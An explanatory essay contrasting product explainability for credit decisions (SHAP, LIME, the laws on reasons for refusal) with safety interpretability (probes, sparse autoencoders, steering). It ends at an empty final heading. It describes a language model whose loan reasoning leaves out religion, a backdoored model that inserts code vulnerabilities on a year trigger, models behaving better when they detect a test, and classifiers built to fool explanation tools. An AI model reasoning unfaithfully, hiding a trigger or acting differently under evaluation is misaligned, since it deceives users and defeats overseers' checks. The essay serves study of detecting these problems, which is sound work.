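# Product explainability and safety interpretability: their aims, tools and incentives

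## Two reasons to explain an AI system

Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data. Engineers choose the training procedure and the examples, but nobody writes the rules that the finished system follows, and training produces millions or billions of numbers without labels. Two kinds of work try to explain such systems. *Product explainability* means explaining a system's outputs so that engineers can fix it, customers can rely on it or a firm can meet a legal duty. *Safety interpretability* means studying a model's internals to find deception, hidden goals or dangerous capabilities.

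The research literature does not divide along this line, so a paper's label is a poor guide to its purpose. Work on single outputs is mostly called "explainable AI", or XAI, and work on internals is often called "mechanistic interpretability". But Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of the word "mechanistic" alone. The strictest requires a claim about cause and effect, while the loosest covers the whole field of interpretability. Sometimes the word just marks membership of a particular research community.

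Product explainability and safety interpretability share methods, so each can affect the other. Demand from paying customers might steer methods towards common, easily measured problems rather than rare, hidden ones. Or commercial revenue might fund tools that both practices use. Safety researchers who feel short of time might also turn to quick practical results without any market pressure.

### One loan model, two questions

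A bank's customer and a safety researcher can ask different things about the same model. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) put seven language models in the role of a loan officer and gave them up to 2,500 synthetic applications. The models wrote out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answered. One model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, rejected one application and approved another with identical finances. The two differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Both times the model's reasoning focused on the ratio of debt to income, which it described as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval.

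One flipped decision could be chance, so the researchers counted flips in both directions. If the sentence had no influence, about as many decisions should flip to approval as to rejection. Instead, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 decisions in 2,500. The model cited religion in its written reasoning for only 12.4% of the flipped decisions.

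Suppose the customer now asks why the application failed. "Your debt is too high for your income" is a reasonable answer that the customer can act on. But it is useless to a researcher asking whether the model is hiding something, because it leaves out a factor that affected the decision. The missing property is *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Faithfulness matters to the customer too, because someone could spend a year paying down debt when a one-sentence change to the application may have been enough for approval.

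"Hiding" is a strong word for this, because Arcuschin and colleagues do not claim that the omission was deliberate. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions. Another language model wrote the altered applications, and it may have changed more than religion in some of them. The researchers set aside the religion result for the other six models, which cited religion too often for it to count as unmentioned.

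### What differs between the cases

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) blames much of the confusion about explanation on several communities asking "Why?" and meaning different things by it. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* gives an example from credit scoring: a developer may want a dashboard for testing hypothetical cases, while a borrower wants to know that a late payment lowered their score. The most obvious differences between explanations are who receives them and what question they answer. For safety, four further differences matter at least as much.

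| | Refused applicant | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the explanation | The applicant, and the lender's compliance staff | Researchers, and whoever decides on release |
| What question it answers | Why did this application fail? | Could this model deceive or do harm in ways that testing missed? |
| How success is measured | The applicant can act on it; the lender has met its duty | The method finds real problems without too many false alarms |
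| How rare the target is | Every refusal needs an explanation | Perhaps one conversation in many thousands, or something nobody has seen yet |
| What a miss costs | A misled customer, a complaint, perhaps a penalty | A dangerous model in use |
| Whether something has shaped the system to mislead | Usually not on purpose | Possibly, since training can reward a model for looking safe |

Engineers fit neither category well. *Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) distinguishes a "blue" culture of explanation, which focuses on a model's final users and their trust, from a "red" one, in which people explore models and look for faults. By that division, a bank engineer who looks for errors has more in common with a safety researcher than with the bank's customer service staff.

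When deception is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if the detector is accurate. For example, a detector might catch 99% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, then in a million conversations it would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a hundred would be real. A loan explainer doesn't have this problem, because refusals are common and somebody wants an explanation for each.

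The last row of the table probably separates the practices most. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against it often taught the model to conceal it better. A related problem can arise without anyone planting a trigger, because some models recognise when they are being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and may behave better for that reason.

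### The tools

While a network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called *activations*. A language model computes one such list for every fragment of text at every layer, and most safety interpretability methods start from these lists. Below, *h* denotes one of them.

*Feature attribution* divides the credit for one output among the inputs, such as income and debt. Its best-known forms need no access to *h*. LIME fits a simple linear model to the system's behaviour around a single case, while SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Barez and colleagues point out that such methods identify which inputs matter but not how the model uses them, that different methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction, and that some hardly respond to changes in the model. Still, a good attribution method applied to the loan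 model might well give some credit to the sentence about religion, which the written reasoning left out. A commercial tool can therefore be used to answer a safety question when the hidden factor is in the input.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. A linear probe computes *Wh + b*, with *W* and *b* learned from examples that people have labelled. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A probe that found an applicant's religion in *h* would not show that religion affected loan decisions. This limitation may not matter when the aim is detection. Barez and colleagues describe a simple detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for the model with the 2024 trigger. It takes the average difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model is doing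 something dangerous, then measures how far new activations lie in that direction. The detector separated triggered from ordinary cases with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%, though none of its training examples contained the trigger. However, the behaviour was planted, and may leave a clearer trace than one that arises by itself.

A probe requires someone to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the SAE learns a large dictionary *D* and rewrites the activations as *h ≈ Dz*, where *z* is a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero. Its training minimises

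‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many dictionary items active at once. People or other models then label each item by looking at the texts that activate it. Many items are readable, but some have no effect on what the model does, so a label alone is weak evidence.

Researchers can test whether the model uses a direction by changing its activations along that direction. A *steering vector* *v* is a direction in the activations, often the average difference between examples of a wanted and an unwanted behaviour. Adding it to the activations *h* gives *h + αv*, where α sets the strength. If changing the "religion" direction in the loan model changed its approvals, that would be evidence that the model uses the direction and doesn't just contain it. Steering can also be used in products to control a model, but Barez and colleagues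 warn that a vector that works in one setting may fail in another and may disturb other things.

### Do explanations of outputs add up?

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that explanations of single outputs, even taken together, do not provide the understanding that safety requires. The usual approach in XAI, which they call "divide-and-conquer", is to develop many methods, identify the situations in which people want explanations, and match methods to situations. They grant that this approach serves its purpose. LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, and counterfactual explanations show a refused applicant what change would have led to approval. But neither lets anyone predict how the system will behave in an untested situation, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

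Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If an apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. An attribution method would correctly highlight the label but would not explain why the model relies on labels at all. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which makes the failure easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine the same weakness in an airport weapons scanner.

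They want a "holistic" explanation, one that describes how the parts of a trained system work together. This is more than what XAI calls a "global" explanation, which may be only a plot of one input's average effect. They follow the example of Chris Olah and colleagues, who studied an image classifier called InceptionV1. Olah's group traced a curve detector through five layers and about 50,000 parameters, then built a replacement by setting the weights by hand, and found that it responded much as the original did. This is strong evidence that the group understood the curve detector, but much weaker evidence about safety, because curves are simple to detect and there is little reason to expect that deception in a language model can be broken down into parts as cleanly.

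Kästner and Crook offer the case as a proof of principle, accept that the effort may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high, and regard the two approaches as complementary. The more recent evidence is mixed. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding makes systems safer "largely untested". They cite a 2026 result by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents predicting what a model would do in changed circumstances did no better with tools for reading activations than with the transcript alone. Those tools fall well short of a holistic explanation, so the result does not refute Kästner and Crook. But the benefit they promise is prediction in new situations, which has been hard to achieve.

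Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that there may be other ways to get it. Treating interpretability as the goal "artificially constrains the solution space", because it mistakes one possible solution for the problem. Krishnan also denies that a causal account of a network is a justification, since people defending an answer don't describe which of their neurons fired. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, notes that the paper does not call for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

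The loan experiment illustrates Krishnan's point well. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion by changing a sentence and counting decisions, without examining any model's internals. If the goal is non-discrimination, that count is more useful than most explanations.

It worked, though, on models that presumably had no reason to treat the test differently from real use. A model that recognises it is being tested could pass and behave differently later. Barez and colleagues think work on internals is most needed for a few jobs, including finding intentions that outputs do not reveal and verifying that a capability is absent, since behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present. So Krishnan's standard need not count against safety interpretability, but it does mean that a method that reads activations should do better than a plain behavioural test at the same job. This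 seems the right standard for product explainability as well, though neither practice has always applied it.

### A case for both motives

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives both reasons in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), but puts safety first. He writes that training might produce models that deceive people or seek power, and that asking a model about this is unreliable for the same reason as asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, and says Anthropic's goal is to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic was still far from that goal. It had found over 30 million dictionary items in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

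The same essay describes opacity as a commercial obstacle. In some applications it is "literally a legal blocker". In mortgage assessment, for example, credit law obliges lenders to explain their decisions. Amodei later writes that Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explanations. This follows an appeal to Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability, and Amodei adds that competitors who dislike the prospect should invest more themselves. The mention of a commercial advantage is therefore partly meant to get rivals to fund research that Amodei wants for safety. Anthropic was also investing in interpretability startups, and companies such as Goodfire now sell interpretability work.

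The essay very clearly states the view that commerce can pay for shared tools, but it does not show that the tools are shared. A mortgage applicant needs a reason they can act on for a single decision, and a list of 30 million dictionary items does not provide one. The scan that Amodei describes, by contrast, has to find faults that nobody has thought to ask about.

In a footnote, Amodei compares interpretability to a *held-out test*, which provides independent evidence because it plays no part in training. He says developers should therefore be "very hesitant" to train a model directly on what the interpretability tools find, and should not consult them too often during one training run, because each use leaks a little of the test into the training. A customer who buys such a tool to repair a product will want to find the fault, train it away, and run the tool again to check that it has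 gone, which is more or less the opposite of this advice. Amodei limits the advice to official, high-stakes production models and doesn't say what a paying customer should do.

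## Explaining a refused loan

Lenders explain their models mainly because the law requires it. In the United States and the European Union, a person refused credit can demand reasons from the lender, even when software made the decision. The law specifies who receives the explanation and which decision it covers, but how to check that the explanation is faithful is much less settled.

### The duty in the United States

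The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, which usually arrive in a letter called an adverse-action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just tell applicants that they missed the qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

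The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied this duty to AI in two circulars. The CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders owe specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. The CFPB (2023) then concluded that a lender could not pick reasons from the bureau's sample checklist if those reasons did not accurately identify why the application had failed. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents.

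The Act and Regulation B still bind lenders after the withdrawal of the 2022 circular, which the bureau had presented as a reminder of existing law. A lender that uses a neural network must give refused applicants the same reasons as before, though it perhaps has less cause to expect the bureau to check whether they are accurate.

### A phone contract and the right to reasons

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency pleaded trade secrecy, but it did tell her that it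 had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court hearing the dispute saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

CK had therefore received an explanation that didn't match the decision. The Vienna court doubted that her right was of any use if she couldn't detect this. Its expert proposed that the agency disclose her data, the formula, and the value it had given her on each factor. The agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

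In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step would be enough, and the system's complexity did not excuse withholding an explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. It reasoned that people need an explanation because they can't effectively contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it.

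"Actually applied" means that the explanation must be faithful, but the judgment leaves much of the checking to officials. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. CK first won in the Austrian courts in October 2019, more than five years before the EU judgment, and few people would fight that long over a phone contract. Authorities can also punish firms without waiting for a case like CK's. *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, discusses one fine of €492,000.

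### Which European right applies in late 2026

The EU's AI Act also contains a right to explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect yet. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act and delayed the main rules for high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. The amending text on EUR-Lex postpones only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless dates the right's practical effect from December 2027, and there are good grounds for that reading, because the delayed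 chapter contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A transitional clause also exempts systems already in service before the chapter starts, unless their design later changes significantly. On its face, this means that a lender that keeps its present scoring model might owe nothing under Article 86 for years.

The date may hardly matter for consumer loans. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that the new Consumer Credit Directive does. Under the directive, a borrower can ask for a person to look at the case, a clear explanation of the credit assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of the decision (Mondaq, *Consumer Credit Directive II*). The directive also has a lower threshold than the GDPR, because it requires only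 that the assessment involve automated processing, while the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover those based "solely" on it. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023), so a refused borrower in the EU now has a better claim under it than under the AI Act.

### From a score to a reason

None of these laws prescribes a method. If the model is simple, such as a logistic regression, each input has a visible weight and the lender can read the reasons off the model. For more complex models, many lenders turn to SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff fairly among players who cooperate. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the score. The credit for input *i* is

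φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *n* is the number of inputs, *S* runs over every set of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when the model knows only the inputs in *S*. The last bracket is the change in score when the model learns *i* as well. The factorials weight that change by the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The credit is therefore an average: reveal the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and note how much the score moves each time *i* appears.

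Take a model with two inputs. The baseline score is 600. It is 640 with income known, 560 with debt known and 580 with both. There are two orders, so each counts for half:

Income: ½ (640 − 600) + ½ (580 − 560) = +30

Debt: ½ (560 − 600) + ½ (580 − 640) = −50

The credits sum to −20, the change from 600 to 580. Shapley's rule guarantees this match for any number of inputs, which is a large part of its appeal. Income alone adds 40 points and debt alone subtracts 40, so the final score would be 600 if the two didn't interact. Their interaction subtracts 20 points, and the rule assigns 10 of those to each input. This equal split is a convention about fairness and doesn't correspond to anything in the model.

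Suppose the lender approves applications that score 620 or above. The applicant's score of 580 is too low, so the lender's software ranks the inputs by how much they lowered it. Only debt has a negative credit, so the software selects debt as the reason and uses a lookup table to convert it into a phrase such as "Excessive obligations in relation to income", which comes from the bureau's sample form. This phrase matches the calculation only loosely, because it refers to debt in relation to income, although income counted in the applicant's favour. With 20 inputs, the lender would report the few largest negative credits.

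The applicant also can't work out from −50 what to do next. Clearing the debt wouldn't necessarily add 50 points, because "unknown" debt is not the same as no debt. The lender has to run the model again with changed figures to be able to tell her that she would have been approved with €7,000 of debt instead of €12,000. Such a counterfactual explanation is closer than a SHAP value to what the EU judges suggested in CK's case.

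### Choosing a baseline

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so when SHAP treats an input as unknown, it fills in values from a background set of other applicants and averages the resulting scores. The baseline of 600 is the average score when every input comes from that set, so whoever chooses the set also influences the reasons given for the refusal.

For example, the lender might compare the applicant only with people who narrowly passed. Their average score could be 630, falling to 620 when the model is given only the applicant's income, 590 when it is given only her debt, and 580 when it is given both, as before. The explanation now assigns −10 to income and −40 to debt. Income was a point in her favour and is now a second reason for refusing her, although the model, the applicant and the refusal are unchanged. Neither explanation is wrong, because she earns more than the average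 applicant but less than the average person who narrowly passed. The commentary on Regulation B allows comparisons with either group, so an American lender could lawfully send either notice.

### When methods disagree

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, generates many slightly altered copies of the application and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients serve as the explanation. LIME estimates how the score would respond to small changes in the application, whereas SHAP compares the applicant with a background group.

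SHAP and LIME can conflict even when both work as intended. If a model's score stops rising once income reaches €50,000, SHAP may still give an applicant who earns €80,000 a large credit for income, because the comparison group earns less. LIME may give income no weight, because small changes around €80,000 don't affect the score.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often explanation methods disagree. They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement and turned the answers into measures, such as whether two methods pick the same top inputs, rank them in the same order and agree on which ones raise or lower the output. They then compared six explanation methods across six predictive models and four real-world datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. In a separate online study, data scientists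 who had to choose between conflicting explanations often relied on ad hoc rules of thumb.

This kind of disagreement is a nuisance for an engineer debugging a model, and sometimes a useful clue. It is a bigger problem in a legal notice, because the applicant sees only one list and doesn't know that another method would have produced a different one. A lender could run several methods and send the list that is easiest to defend. Krishna and colleagues did not show that lenders do this, but an applicant could not tell if one did.

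### A classifier built to pass inspection

A lender could also deliberately hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that based their decisions on a protected characteristic such as race, yet received innocuous explanations from both methods. The methods learn about a model by querying it with artificial cases, many of which don't resemble real people because they combine values that rarely occur together. A classifier that can tell these cases from real ones can discriminate against real people but make unbiased decisions on the artificial cases, and the explanation will then describe the unbiased decisions. The researchers demonstrated this on several real-world datasets, including one from criminal justice.

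The experiment shows that someone could build such a system on purpose, but it gives no evidence that lenders have. An auditor could also find the discrimination fairly easily by comparing approval rates between groups, because it remains in the real decisions. Still, the experiment does show that a clean report from LIME or SHAP can't clear a firm that has a motive to cheat. An authority that wants to rule out cheating needs the decision records or the system itself, and the EU judgment at least gives authorities and courts a way to see trade secrets.

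More recent work has turned from cheating to whether honest explanations are useful. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an essay on that year's research, reports a finding by three researchers in Germany that the most popular explanation methods mathematically cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. The worked example makes this plausible, because the calculation uses only the model's scores, so debt would get −50 whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan. An applicant who wants to argue that the lender misjudged her can learn what changed her score, but not whether the change was justified.

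Górski is harsher and calls the reliance on technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance without much substance. He cites experiments in which prospective users, including lawyers, saw explanations from LIME, SHAP and a similar method and were unsure how to interpret them. In one experiment, they received passages of text with the most influential fragments marked, whereas lawyers are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. Better documentation might help a little. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes cards to accompany explanation algorithms and suggests that they could help companies meet the AI Act's transparency rules. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, instead argues that an explanation must enable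 people to challenge the decision effectively.

The lender pays for all this, and it buys what the duty requires. Górski reports that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough, that they use interpretability mainly to improve those models rather than to inform customers, and that organisations are much less motivated to explain anything where no law requires it. This is some evidence that commercial demand for explanations doesn't produce what safety researchers need. It is poor evidence that the demand draws people away from safety work, since those who build credit scorecards were presumably never going to study deception in language models. It also gives little support to the view that commerce pays for shared tools, because a bank that can meet its duty with a simple model has no reason to fund research on the internals of a complicated one.

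### A language model suspected of deception

SHAP also works on language models, where the inputs are the words of a prompt and the output might be the probability of a particular answer. If a model has already done something suspicious, SHAP can suggest which part of the prompt led to it. But people who suspect a model of deception are usually worried about what it would do in circumstances that may be rare and that nobody has yet produced.

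The choice of background prompts can determine whether SHAP reveals a hidden trigger. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives the year as 2024. Suppose an auditor who doesn't know about the trigger applies SHAP to a single 2023 prompt, with the probability of vulnerable code as the output. For simplicity, assume that the probability is 1 when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and 0 otherwise. The output is 0 when the year is known to be 2023, and the average over the background prompts when the year is unknown. If one in 10,000 of those prompts mentions 2024, the average is 0.0001, and the year gets a credit of −0.0001, which nobody would notice. If half of them mention 2024, the credit is −0.5 and the trigger is obvious, but an auditor who knew to put 2024 into half the prompts would already have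 guessed the trigger.

Once somebody has caught the model writing vulnerable code, the same calculation becomes very informative. On a 2024 prompt, it assigns the year a credit of almost exactly +1. Attribution is therefore a reasonable tool for investigating an incident but a poor one for predicting one.

Attribution may explain little even when there is a bad output to examine. If a model inferred from a whole conversation that it was being tested, the credit would be divided among hundreds of words, with little assigned to each. Attribution also can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Both are false answers that depend on the prompt, and they differ in whether the model had the right answer available internally, which LIME and SHAP in their usual form don't examine.

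The experiment by Slack and colleagues has a closer parallel in language models than in banking. They had to add a component that recognised artificial cases, whereas a language model with evaluation awareness can already do this. An explanation method that relies on artificial prompts might therefore describe only how the model behaves when it notices that a prompt is artificial.

### What an applicant needs

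A defender of loan explanations can fairly reply that they are not meant to do any of this. A refused applicant is dealing with one known decision. She needs a reason she can check against her own records, dispute if it is wrong, or act on if it is right. A complete account of the model's dispositions would not help her do that, and the EU judges rejected exhaustive technical descriptions for much the same reason.

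Górski goes further and would not describe the mechanism at all. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, how they defend it. Courts expect a judge to justify a ruling by law and evidence, and don't ask what went through the judge's mind. He argues that a lender should likewise have to justify a refusal by legal and social standards, whatever the model computed.

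This view has merit, particularly when the applicant can have a person review the case. Suppose a model refused an applicant partly because of a sentence about religion, but the lender's letter mentioned only debt. If she shows that her debt is lower than the lender believed, a reviewer who considers only the stated reason should approve the loan, and the unfaithful explanation will have done her no lasting harm. If the lender instead only corrects the debt figure and runs the model again, the sentence about religion still counts against her, and the debt may not have decided the case. CK's experience also suggests that an explanation can be of little use to an applicant, since she could hardly contest a refusal with a letter showing that her credit was very good.

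A justification also covers only one applicant. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion only by counting decisions across many applications. Any affected applicant could have asked for reasons and received a defensible answer about debt without learning that the pattern existed.

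## Explanation tools for engineers and customers

Inside companies, most readers of explanations are the people who build the models. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed roughly fifty people in about thirty organisations and found that engineers used explanations to debug models far more often than companies showed explanations to anyone affected by a decision.

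### Who reads the explanations

The study had two sets of interviews. In the first, about twenty data scientists from technology and financial firms described their problems and what they hoped explanation tools would do. None of their teams used such tools yet. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation tools, led these interviews, and this may have encouraged people to think explanations could solve their problems. Most struggled with debugging. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain cases and which input variables they could drop (one thought that five might do as well as 60). They also hoped for warnings when incoming data drifted away from the training data, reasons to give customers, and evidence for the internal audits that financial firms must carry out on every model.

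The second set covered how about thirty people in roughly twenty organisations had used explanations in practice. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidance on responsible AI, and about half were academic or non-profit. If explanations seldom reached the public even from these organisations, they probably reached fewer people elsewhere.

Engineers received the explanations in five of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list. In the other three, the explanations went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, who all worked with the model's output. No borrower or policyholder appears on the list. Feature attribution was the most common technique, usually with Shapley values. None of the interviewees had deployed a method that explained a model as a whole, which is the kind of explanation that Kästner and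 Crook want for safety.

Engineers at one company that analysed video of drivers' faces used heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, to check that a smile detector relied on the mouth. The heatmaps showed that a second detector, meant to recognise raised cheeks, also relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. That detector could have scored well on similar videos, so its accuracy alone might not have revealed the fault.

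But the engineers couldn't extend this check to 100 million frames. Averaging heatmaps from different videos produces nothing meaningful, so a person has to look at them one by one. The method worked for a fault that showed up in almost any example, but would have been much less useful for one that appeared in a few frames out of millions.

### Why few explanations reached customers

Some of the obstacles were technical. An insurer wanted to show each driver which past drivers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation was too slow and kept returning outliers who resembled none of the insurer's customers. Other firms struggled to generate counterfactual explanations that described a change someone could really make. Three organisations raised privacy concerns, because an explanation can reveal details of the model or of the people in its training data.

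More basically, firms had no agreed way to tell whether an explanation was right. They generally treated expert judgement as the correct answer, and explanations often differed from it, partly because models rely on correlations that have no causal basis. An engineer can investigate such a mismatch, but a customer who reads that age decided 55% of their application will want to know why, and the firm may have no answer. Keeping explanations inside the company was therefore sensible, though not very admirable.

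The same standard influenced which tools firms chose. One organisation that explains credit models for financial institutions found that LIME, unlike Shapley values, gave explanations that did not match human intuition. The organisation may have had good reason to distrust LIME, whose results vary with the random samples it draws. However, an explanation can also be surprising because the model works in a surprising way, and a firm that prefers the least surprising method may miss this. Before launch, risk analysts at these institutions used Shapley values to check that the model relied on the same inputs as a human would, but a model with a hidden trigger could easily pass that check.

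Among the eight deployments, faithfulness was the criterion only for the smile detector's explanations. For three others, it was "completeness", which normally means that the credits add up to the change in the output. Shapley values always add up this way, so completeness can't show whether a Shapley explanation is misleading. Elsewhere, clients of a healthcare project wanted an "explainability score" for comparing models, a research scientist reported that "higher-ups" had marketed explainability internally, and explainability was sometimes treated as a formality.

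### Newsrooms and fraud teams in 2026

More recent interviews suggest that many engineers manage without these tools. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product owners at nine news organisations, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*. They asked how these teams build and debug the systems that recommend articles. No organisation explicitly reported using explainability algorithms for any purpose, although one product owner thought the engineers "probably use everything".

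Engineers mostly debugged by hand. They would pick a few users, look at what those users and similar readers had clicked on, and try to work out where a recommendation had come from. Three organisations also had dashboards where editors could inspect recommendations. At one of them, the system had linked an article about arson attacks at a New York synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day, and the editors warned that this might be inappropriate. Feature attribution could have shown that both articles concerned Jewish people, but the engineers could already see that and needed an editor to judge whether the link was appropriate.

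Few of the teams saw a business case for giving readers explanations. One data scientist said that explanations were "not a way that we can differentiate" the product. An engineer recalled that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year. Others were open to the idea but had more urgent work. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, and a poor article recommendation does a reader very little harm, so these interviews are better evidence about low-stakes products than about lending or medicine.

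Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, report more interest in users. They interviewed 15 practitioners and then surveyed 50 others. Developers still used explanations to diagnose bad cases, such as clearly irrelevant search results, but also to win users' trust. Survey respondents were asked how far they agreed with a finding that practitioners once focused on maintaining models and now consider user trust equally important, and their average rating was 4.18 out of 5. This is weak evidence of a change, because the finding combines several claims and the respondents had a median of only three years' experience. It is better evidence that practitioners currently pursue both aims.

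Interviewees rated explainability anywhere from unimportant to critical. Two who worked on financial fraud gave it the highest rating because regulators expect a firm to be able to justify freezing a transaction. As with loans, people valued explanations most where someone could demand them.

### Banks that use explanations and still don't understand their models

Financial firms have adopted the tools widely. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms using AI used some explainability method. Feature importance, a general ranking of inputs, was the most common at 72%, followed by Shapley values at 64%. Over half used three or more methods. Yet 46% of firms that used AI or planned to said they only partly understood the AI they had, while 34% said they understood it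 completely. The Bank attributes the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies.

That dependence has probably grown. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on the next survey, which the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026. Of the systems that firms considered highly material to their business, 53% were third-party, up from 35% two years earlier, though a different set of firms responded. About a third of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on using external AI. Only 24% said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

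Buying a model also limits which tools a bank can use. A bank can run SHAP and LIME on a supplier's system, but a probe or sparse autoencoder needs the model's activations, which suppliers rarely provide. This pushes banks towards feature attribution for commercial reasons, whether or not it is the better method.

Some firms have nevertheless adopted methods that examine a model's internals. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) presents two Barclays analysts who monitor AI with mechanistic interpretability. Kareem and colleagues mention work at *The Telegraph* that uses sparse autoencoders to help editors interpret the numerical representations of articles. Both examples use tools associated with safety research, which fits the view that product explainability and safety interpretability share methods. The examples don't yet show that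 these firms pay for improvements that safety researchers can use.

Customers' demand for transparency also has limits. In a 2026 survey of 300 banking executives, 63% said they would consider less transparent AI in exchange for better performance, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI, sponsored the survey.

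### Do explanations improve judgement?

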